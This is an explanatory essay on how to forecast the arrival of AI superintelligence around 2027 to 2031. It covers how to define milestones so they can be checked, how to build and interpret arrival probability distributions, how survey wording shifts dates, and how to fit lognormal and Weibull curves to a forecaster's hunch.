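# Forecasting superintelligence for 2027 to 2031, and how to state a low-confidence date

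## What a forecast of superintelligence by about 2030 says

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, at roughly human level across most cognitive work, though people draw the line in different places. Full AI capability, which lies between the two, means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. TED-AI would arrive before ASI, but forecasters who expect AI to improve itself quickly put the two dates close together.

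None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they are right to rope up beforehand, and at some point they all agree that they are above it. So even in hindsight, two honest people might disagree about the year a threshold was crossed.

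Discussion centres on roughly 2027 to 2031 because AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If better models speed up research, which then produces better models sooner, superintelligence is more likely in the next few years than a steady trend would suggest. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to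 *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

The evidence is more limited than the reaction to it might suggest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI, using a similar metric on its own models, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. METR itself cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without human help. So some well-informed people put much of their probability on superintelligence arriving between 2027 and 2031, while others who have seen the same evidence put most of theirs on later dates.

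### Probability for something that happens once

Superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can count how often it arrives by 2030. Scott Alexander fairly presents the objection to assigning probabilities to such events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Anyone can check the 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn of 400 white and 600 black balls by drawing repeatedly, but a 45% chance that people land on Mars before 2050 seems to come out of nowhere.

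The usual answer is that a probability can also express a person's degree of belief, or credence. Alexander defends this use partly because words are too vague. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency might act quite differently in the two cases. His stronger argument is that some forecasters have good track records on one-off questions. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, answers questions such as whether Congress will impeach a particular president, and events it gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Forecasters call this match calibration. Rounding those answers up to 20% would make them less accurate, so the 17% was informative even though each event could happen only once.

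This defence is weaker for superintelligence than for impeachments. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, and nobody has such a record on the arrival of superintelligence. Alexander concedes that people hold credences about AI less firmly than those about Mars or elections. He still prefers a number because the alternative is a vaguer word for the same weakly held opinion, and he seems right on that narrower point.

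A credence also doesn't show how much the person who holds it knows. Alexander asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, from a coin biased in an unknown direction, and from an unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has randomly labelled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time. He adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should also say 50%. That rule cannot work for dates, because someone who gave 50% to arrival before 2030 out of pure ignorance would also have to give 50% to arrival before 2040, leaving no probability for the 2030s. Anyone with a hunch about a date already relies on some belief about how fast AI develops.

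### The arrival distribution

A single probability settles a single question, such as whether TED-AI will exist by the end of 2028. To cover every year at once, a forecaster spreads 100% over all the possible dates, with a share for "never" if she thinks it possible. This is an arrival distribution, and there are two ways to draw it. On a density curve, time runs along the bottom and the curve stands highest where she has packed the most probability; the area between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. A cumulative curve adds up that area from the left. It starts near zero, climbs, and levels off at 100%, or at 90% if she has kept 10% for "never". (If she keeps more than half for "never", the curve does not reach 50% and her forecast has no median date.)

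Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published such a curve for TED-AI in early 2026. He has since moved to earlier dates, but the figures here describe that version, as reported in Ord's essay for Forethought. The density curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028, the modal year, which Kokotajlo thought more likely than any other single year. It then trails off for decades. His median date, where the cumulative curve crosses 50%, is in 2030. The cumulative curve crosses 10% in 2027 and 90% some time after 2050. Those two dates bound his 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

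Even the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast, 2028, was unlikely. He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the forecast's peak, and the chance for 2028 alone was smaller. Ord puts the probability of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, at 28%. At least 10 points of that fall in 2027 or earlier, because the 80% interval starts in 2027. That leaves at most about 18% for 2028, so Kokotajlo should have been willing to bet against that year at four to one.

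The right-hand tail is long because an event that has not happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected but can come decades later. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly further into the future, so if progress disappoints, the same uncertainty covers more calendar years. A probability of half a percent a year for forty years adds up to 20%, even though such a tail can look like zero on a chart.

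The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Ord splits Kokotajlo's curve by presidential term, which allows a rough calculation of the rate for each term. It is the term's share of the probability divided by the probability that the event has not happened by the time the term begins.

| Period | Share of probability | Unspent at the start | Hazard over the period | Hazard per year, roughly |
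|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 24% | | |

The yearly figures assume three years left in the first period and a constant hazard within each period. They rise and then fall, which fits a forecaster who thinks the current surge of investment and automation will either produce superintelligence fairly soon or meet a serious obstacle.

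If January 2029 comes without TED-AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime, he should update by the hazard rate. That means removing the 28% he had assigned to the period before then and scaling up the rest, which raises the chance for the 2029–2033 term from 35% to 49%. A common mistake is to shift the whole curve three years later instead.

Some distributions are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed in November that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. A reader who thinks a pause is plausible has to move some of the probability in their distribution to later years before comparing it with a forecast of what will actually happen.

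### What "ASI in 2028" can mean

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when his team began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Alexander, who helped with the writing, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that real events would outpace only about one time in five. Eli Lifland, also on the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant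 the median or the mode. Some newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change in the forecast look larger than it was.

A year can also be a deadline for preparation. Somebody who says "plan for 2028" may well think arrival by then unlikely. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* wants most people to prepare for early arrival, arguing that this work has more leverage because less will have changed by then, which makes plans easier to fit to the circumstances, and because early arrival is the riskier case. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan that has no fallback if the crucial events come later. Companies also give dates as targets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an AI researcher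 by March 2028. That is good evidence of what OpenAI is trying to do, but weaker evidence of what will exist by then.

Even with the date fixed at 2028, the strength of the claim can be unclear. "It could happen by 2028" means only that the probability is large enough to matter. "It will probably happen by 2028" means that the probability is above 50%, so the median is no later than the end of that year. "2028 is the most likely year" means only that 2028 is more likely than any other single year, and a forecaster who spreads her belief thinly over a century might give her most likely year 3%. Based on his early-2026 curve, Kokotajlo could say without contradiction that TED-AI could arrive by 2028, that 2028 was the most likely year, and that TED-AI would probably not arrive by 2028.

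Ord thinks that much of the dispute between early and late forecasters comes from a difference in emphasis. People worried about catastrophe stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative voices stress that it is more likely to take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038. But Ord and Kokotajlo do disagree, since Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for a similar threshold.

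### Soft forecasts

Most people who name a year near 2030 offer it as a soft forecast, meaning that they have low confidence in it and expect to revise it. A forecast can also be wide, meaning that it spreads probability across the possible outcomes, and it can have either property without the other. The forecast for a fair coin toss is wide but not soft, because no amount of study will move a sensible person off 50%. If the coin's bias is unknown, the forecast also starts at 50%, but a dozen tosses could shift it a long way. Forecasts of superintelligence are usually wide, and new evidence could shift them a long way too.

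Alexander holds his forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* with low confidence, and he states it well. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes the remaining 25% partly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He separately estimates the time from AGI to AI smarter than top human geniuses, with a median of four years, so that readers do not mistake his AGI date for a superintelligence date. He also lists what could make him wrong in each direction, such as AI that improves itself faster than he expects, or a shortage of computing power around 2028. A commenter on the forum LessWrong expressed his uncertainty less neatly. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he compared his views with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, rechecked his numbers,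 corrected himself, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Readers can still expect a forecaster to keep the same definition of superintelligence and to give coherent probabilities, so that arrival by 2030 is never less likely than arrival by 2028. Forecasters should also update on relevant evidence and not misrepresent later what they predicted. The named year is not a promise, though Ord thinks most people treat it as one, taking it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

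How much a forecaster can fairly be criticised depends on the probability they gave to what happened. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve puts the probability that TED-AI will not have arrived by January 2029 at 72%. If it hasn't, a sceptic who gave that outcome 95% will have done better by a factor of about 1.3, which is only weak evidence against his forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a riskier forecast in early 2025. Ord quotes him as saying that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second part is a much stronger claim than the first. If "almost certainly" meant 95% and 2030 ends without such systems, Amodei will have given 5% to what happened, and a sceptic who gave it 80% will have given it sixteen times as much.

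## Defining the event so that the forecast can be checked

To score Amodei's forecast at the end of 2030, people will have to decide what counts as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." If they decide only then, his admirers will be tempted to choose an easy standard and his critics a hard one. A forecaster can avoid that argument by defining the event in advance, and the definition she chooses may move her date by decades.

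### The milestones in use

The AI Futures Project starts with milestones inside AI companies. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, so the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, which makes the human researchers obsolete. TED-AI and ASI extend beyond AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. The group describes how its model gets from research ability to general ability as very rough.

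For ASI to count as "much better than the best humans", the group requires its lead over them to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This is easy to apply in chess, where players have numerical ratings. If the median professional were rated 2,500 and the champion 2,850, ASI would need a rating of 3,550. Law and medicine have no such scale, so in those fields the ratio shows how large a lead the group has in mind, but nobody can use it to measure whether an AI has that lead.

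A list of tests is easier to check. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on a public forecasting site, now goes by the name "weakly general AI". It covers a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
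- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could easily do all of these. The system must also be unified enough to explain, for instance, its reasoning on an SAT problem, so developers can't just combine four specialised programs.

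Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI", which the forecasting site Manifold reproduces as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. It must also do well on a broad set of exam questions and on interview-level programming problems, and, given a suitable robot body and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1970s Ferrari racing car.

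The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition of AGI used in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In every mainly non-physical occupation, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale, so a system that a company kept to itself would not count, and it must cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. However, a footnote to the same post sets a higher standard of skill, describing AGI as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

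Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) used two more terms in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both, they told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the abbreviation HLMI for a lower standard, machines that can collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

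| Milestone | Human standard | Physical work? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | A project's entire coding staff | No | Nobody named |
| SAR | The best human AI researcher | No | Nobody named |
| TED-AI | Top experts | No | Nobody named |
| ASI | Far above the best humans | No | Nobody named |
| Weakly general AI | A typical college-educated person | No | The question's author and two experts, if there is a dispute |
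| General AI | At least some humans | Yes, the model car | The question's author and two experts |
| LEAP's AGI | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | No | A majority of the panel |
| HLMI in the 2023 survey | Human workers | Yes, as worded | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Human workers | Yes | Nobody named |

### How far wording moves the date

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues found this gap surprising, since an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates from the next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as 2042 and 2098, still 56 years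 apart.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or assumed that full automation required adoption, despite being told otherwise.

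That last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that report, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, checked it. If they missed the mistake, some survey respondents probably made it too.

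The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Researchers who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while answers from those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. A ten-year difference between two forecasts may therefore reflect the questions more than the forecasters' views of AI. But the questions don't explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people in the same organisation, with the same definition and data, still reach very different conclusions.

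### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that people often confuse. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when AI has measurable, large-scale effects on areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. So a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

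The stages can be far apart. After US factories began to adopt electric power, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing. AI may spread faster, because companies can deliver software over the internet and capable systems might help with their own deployment. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander forecasts this delay separately, measuring from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Simply adding ten years to his AGI median of 2034 gives about 2044, which is a forecast of workplace adoption rather than AI capability.

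A forecaster should say which stage the forecast refers to and whether a secret system counts. An Automated Coder could exist for months before outsiders knew about it. Metaculus dates its milestones from the first public description of the system, so secrecy would make the recorded dates later.

### Conditional forecasts

A date also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when its milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The newer forecasts are clearer, but they don't predict when the milestones will actually arrive.

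The condition makes these forecasts harder to check. Development never goes as fast as it could, so a forecaster whose date passes can always point to some delay. The check may also be biased, because governments may be most likely to intervene when superintelligence looks close. If so, the cases without intervention will disproportionately be those in which progress was slow anyway, and checking the forecasts only in those cases would make a good model look too optimistic about speed.

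LEAP's headline median date of 2050 depends on a different condition: that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives about 40%, so the unconditional median is later. Interpolating between the panel's conditional 50% date of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065 puts the unconditional median at around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as if they came from one person, but quoting "AGI by 2050" without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

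### Why a vague concept can still be useful

Ord argues in Forethought that terms such as AGI can be useful even though nobody can define them sharply, which some commentators take as proof that they are useless. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers are heading for. The concept helps them most while they are on the ground planning their route, and least when they are in thin mist, arguing about whether they have arrived.

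AGI may already have reached that stage. Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that current AI qualifies. He would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought ASI existed. The poll is small, but it suggests that most researchers think superintelligence is still in the future, which is when Ord thinks a vague term is most useful.

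His argument is convincing for planning, since a government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence doesn't need to know the exact month it will arrive. Scoring requires a more precise definition, especially for a forecast of 2027 to 2031. If reasonable people could disagree by two years about when AI crossed the threshold, that disagreement would cover a large part of the window. The forecaster can keep the vague concept for planning and choose a more precise event as a stand-in for scoring.

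### Faults in existing questions

A stand-in can be much easier to achieve than the event it represents. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick argued in February that AI had met every criterion for "weakly general AI" except the one for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. He credited three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet every criterion, but few people would expect the world to change when one does. The harder question may have the same weakness. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, seven traders put the chance that the first system to meet the criteria won't deserve the name AGI at 76%. Seven traders are too few to show a consensus, but the risk they identify is real, because a system could pass every test and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job.

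An unnecessary criterion can instead delay resolution. Software that could outthink every scientist would not count as "general AI" until it had also assembled the toy Ferrari. That requirement makes sense if the forecaster cares about factory work, but it could delay the resolution of a forecast about cognitive superintelligence for reasons unrelated to cognition. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasting sites probably give earlier dates than surveys because concrete criteria narrow the target. But a criterion like the Ferrari test can also push the date later, so readers need to check the criteria before correcting for any bias. In autumn 2026, Metaculus forecasters had medians of September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 2030 for "general AI".

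One easy criterion can also distort other forecasts. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months to pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. If that interval begins when the "weakly general" criteria are met, a delay with the Atari game would shorten it without bringing superintelligence any closer.

Other faults lie in how a question resolves. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous", so its forecasters never got a usable answer. A question tied to an outside contest needs a fallback. Both Metaculus AGI questions can resolve on a confident, credible statement by the system's developers, who may gain from making one. Wording can also change after people have forecast. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% on every subject in the exam-question set and a 90% average, but a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus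 AGI Question* requires only the average. Earlier forecasters may therefore have been predicting a slightly harder event.

### Rewriting "ASI around 2029"

A forecast of "ASI around 2029" could mean that ASI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, or that 2029 is the forecaster's median. Changing it to "ASI by 31 December 2029" removes the ambiguity, provided the forecaster understands that arrival in 2027 would also count.

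The threshold needs more work. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" could become 36 out of 40 non-physical occupations, with the 40 chosen at random now so that nobody can pick favourable ones later. "Much better than the best humans" could mean that expert judges prefer the AI's work in nine out of ten blind comparisons. The human specialists should work without AI, or the standard will rise with every new model. The colleague is forecasting capability, so she doesn't need to limit cost or require that the system be on sale. She should choose tasks with results that people can check, such as a proof or a design that engineers can build and test, because judges may not recognise work that is better than anything they have seen.

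Someone must then decide whether the event has happened. The forecaster could name a panel of five people in advance, including some who expect superintelligence early and some who expect it late. Her forecast is then partly a forecast of their verdict. If she gives the event a 30% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 10% chance of announcing it if it doesn't, she should give a "yes" verdict a 34% chance.

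Finally, she needs a condition that someone can verify. "As fast as is technically feasible" is too strict, but a halt or cap on training lasting six months is a matter of public record if a government imposes it. The condition must stop applying once ASI exists. Otherwise, a government that responded to ASI in 2028 by halting all training would cancel a correct forecast. The result might read:

> By 31 December 2029, will a single AI system exist that outperforms the best human specialists in at least 36 out of 40 non-physical occupations? The system outperforms them in an occupation if expert judges, not knowing who or what produced the work, prefer its work to that of the best specialists working without AI in at least 90% of comparisons. The author will draw the occupations at random from an official list in December 2026 and publish them with the tasks' marking rules. Five people named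 in advance will decide the question by majority vote by 30 June 2030. A system they cannot test does not count. The question is void if, before any such system exists, a law, government order or public agreement among leading developers halts or caps the training of the most capable models for six months or more in total.

The colleague may give this a lower probability than she gave "ASI by the end of 2029", because a company might refuse to let the panel test its system, or the system might excel in 35 occupations and fail in five. She should publish both numbers, because the difference between them is her estimate of how likely the question is to miss what she meant. She should also give an unconditional probability for readers who want to know what she thinks will happen.

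## Turning a hunch into a probability distribution

Suppose a colleague has decided what she means by ASI and, when pressed for a date, says, "Maybe around 2028, but I'm not sure at all." She can turn this into a probability distribution over arrival dates by asking herself a few questions.

### From a year to a few probabilities

The colleague first needs to choose a probability that ASI never arrives, so that she can say whether her other percentages are shares of all outcomes or only of those in which it does. "Never" covers a permanent ban, a catastrophe that ends AI research, and the possibility that nobody can build ASI as she has defined it. She wants more time to think about this, so for now her percentages assume that ASI will arrive eventually.

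Next, she estimates the two ends of the distribution. For the early end, she first describes how ASI could arrive surprisingly soon, with AI already speeding up AI research, and then gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. For the late end, she imagines that it is 2060, there is still no ASI, and she has to explain why. She finds this easier than she expected (perhaps computing power ran short, or AI never quite learned some essential skill) and puts the chance of no ASI by then at roughly 10%. She doesn't trust this second estimate much, so she keeps it as a check.

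If she had started from her best guess, she would probably have said 2028 and added a year or two on each side. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people were less overconfident when they estimated the low and high ends separately than when they gave a range in one step.

She then finds the median by bisection, cutting the remaining range roughly in half until she can't choose between the halves. She thinks ASI is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2043, and also by the end of 2035, but more likely to arrive after the end of 2030 than before it. At the end of 2032 she has no preference, so that is her median. It is four years after the year she first named, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

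These numbers may still mean little to her, so she tests each one with the equivalent-bet method, which compares it to a lottery with known odds. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, ten of them red. She can win a prize if ASI arrives by the end of 2027, or the same prize if she draws a red ball. If she prefers to bet on ASI, her credence is above 10%, and she adds red balls until she has no preference. If she prefers the urn, she removes red balls until she reaches the same point. People who can't feel the difference between 5% and 10% can often say which of two bets they would rather have.

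Money might be worth much less after superintelligence arrives. This makes a prize that she collects only in that world less attractive, so she may choose the urn even if her credence is 10%. Offering her a bet against superintelligence doesn't expose the bias, because she will overrate that bet by exactly as much and the two answers will still add up to 100%. She can reduce this bias by imagining that somebody who already knows the outcome will pay her today.

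### What protocols and training add

Statisticians have formal protocols for this kind of questioning, and one of the best known is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed it for questions with too little data to answer directly. A facilitator gives several experts the same summary of the evidence and some practice questions. Each expert then privately gives plausible limits, a median and quartiles, which divide each half of the probability in half again. The experts compare the resulting curves and argue about the differences. Finally, they agree on a curve that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. A lone forecaster can copy everything except the argument. The written record of evidence and reasons is probably the most useful part to copy, because she can later use it to see what she was relying on.

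The practice questions matter because people's intervals are usually too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges, instead of 2%. Feedback cut the misses by roughly half, which was still far too many. Later evidence from forecasting tournaments is more encouraging. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6–11% more accurate than a control group's.

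Those forecasters were answering geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within a year, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has shown that training improves forecasts of a technology that may be decades away. Training might stop the colleague from giving absurdly narrow intervals, but it can't teach her how fast AI will improve. How much further she should widen her forecast and how well it fits base rates and measured trends are separate questions.

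### Years or probabilities

So far, the colleague has mostly named dates for given probabilities. She could instead have given probabilities for fixed dates. Both methods would produce the same curve if her beliefs were perfectly coherent, but in surveys of AI researchers they produce different curves.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues assigned each researcher to one format at random. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the unprocessed median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

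| Chance of arrival | Wait, when asked for the year | Wait, when asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | |

For a date twenty years away, the typical answer was therefore 50% in one group and 30% in the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same effect for every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* found that predicted waits in 2019 were 57% shorter when researchers named years rather than probabilities. Sarma and colleagues say such effects shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years. Grace and colleagues calculated the 17-year and 34-year waits they reported for 2023 by fitting curves to the same answers the table summarizes.

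Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The cause of the difference is uncertain too. Respondents who see dates ten, twenty and forty years away may infer that forty years is a reasonable wait. In the other format, respondents have to name a year by which the event is 90% likely, even if they think it might never happen.

If the colleague's answers shifted as much as the researchers' did, her median wait would double from six years to twelve, moving her median date to the end of 2038. The effect may well be smaller over such short periods, but it is large enough to be worth checking. To check for it, she could wait a day or so and then, without looking at her earlier answers, give probabilities for the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2040. If the two sets disagree, she should go back to her reasons, and if those don't settle it, she can average the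 two curves.

Replacing numbers with words can also change an answer. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a survey of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. About 26% of the superforecasters, who have top records in such contests, gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. But about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within fifty years, meaning by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

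A forecaster should record the exact wording of the question with the answer. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the original question's wording did not support treating the answers as probabilities of that kind.

### Fitting a curve

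The colleague is now fairly happy with two points, 10% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. To get probabilities for other dates, she needs a curve that passes through both. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It suits waiting times because they can't be negative but can be very long.

She counts from 1 January 2027, which ignores the small chance of arrival in the last weeks of 2026. Her 10% point is one year away and her median is six years away. A lognormal curve is symmetrical in ratios, so a wait of a sixth of the median or less is as likely as a wait of six times the median or more. Since she gave 10% to a wait of one year or less, the curve also gives 10% to a wait of more than 36 years. Her 90% point is therefore the end of 2062.

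The width of the curve is a number called sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. Ten per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, and the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so sigma is 1.79 / 1.28, or about 1.40. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then

Φ((ln *t* − ln 6) / 1.40),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For five years, the expression in brackets is −0.13 and the chance is about 45%. The same calculation for the other years gives:

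| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 12% | 22% |
| 2029 | 9% | 31% |
| 2030 | 8% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |

So "maybe around 2028" was right in one sense, since 2028 is the most likely single year. But she gives that year less than a one-in-eight chance, and she thinks it slightly more likely than not that ASI will not arrive at any point from 2027 to 2031.

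She should now look for results she doesn't believe. The 90% point is reassuringly close to the 2060 she gave when imagining a long wait. But suppose 10% by the end of 2027 seems too high to her for something only a year away, and she cuts it to 5%. Sigma falls to about 1.09, and the 90% point moves from the end of 2062 to early 2051. Making early arrival less likely has also made a very long wait less likely, which she may not have intended. Changing one end of the lognormal also changes the other, so she has to recheck the other end after each adjustment.

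### Adding a chance of "never"

The colleague then decides there is a 10% chance that ASI will never arrive. Her earlier answers assumed that it would, so she multiplies every probability on the original curve by 0.9. The chance of arrival from 2027 to 2031 falls from 45% to 40%, and the chance for 2028 from about 12% to 10%. Her median moves to April 2034, when the original curve reaches 55.6%, because 90% of 55.6% is 50%.

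The late end changes more. Her curve never quite reaches 90%, so she has no 90% date to set the upper limit of her 80% interval. The chance that ASI has not arrived by the end of 2062 rises from 10% to 19%.

If she had already allowed for "never" when she gave 10% and 50%, multiplying by 0.9 would count it twice. She would instead need a new curve that reaches 11.1% by the end of 2027 and 55.6% by the end of 2032, which she would then multiply by 0.9. The result for 2027 to 2031 would still be 45%. How she understood the question changes the result by five percentage points, so it helps to settle the share for "never" at the start.

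### What depends on the shape of the curve

Nothing she said requires a lognormal. The Weibull, a curve engineers often use to model the time until a part fails, can pass through the same two points.

| | Lognormal | Lognormal with 10% "never" | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival from 2027 to 2031 | 45% | 40% | 44% |
| Median | End of 2032 | April 2034 | End of 2032 |
| Most likely single year | 2028 (12%) | 2028 (10%) | 2027 (10%) |
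| Arrival by the end of 2050 | 84% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% date | End of 2062 | None | October 2045 |
| No ASI by the end of 2100 | 4% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

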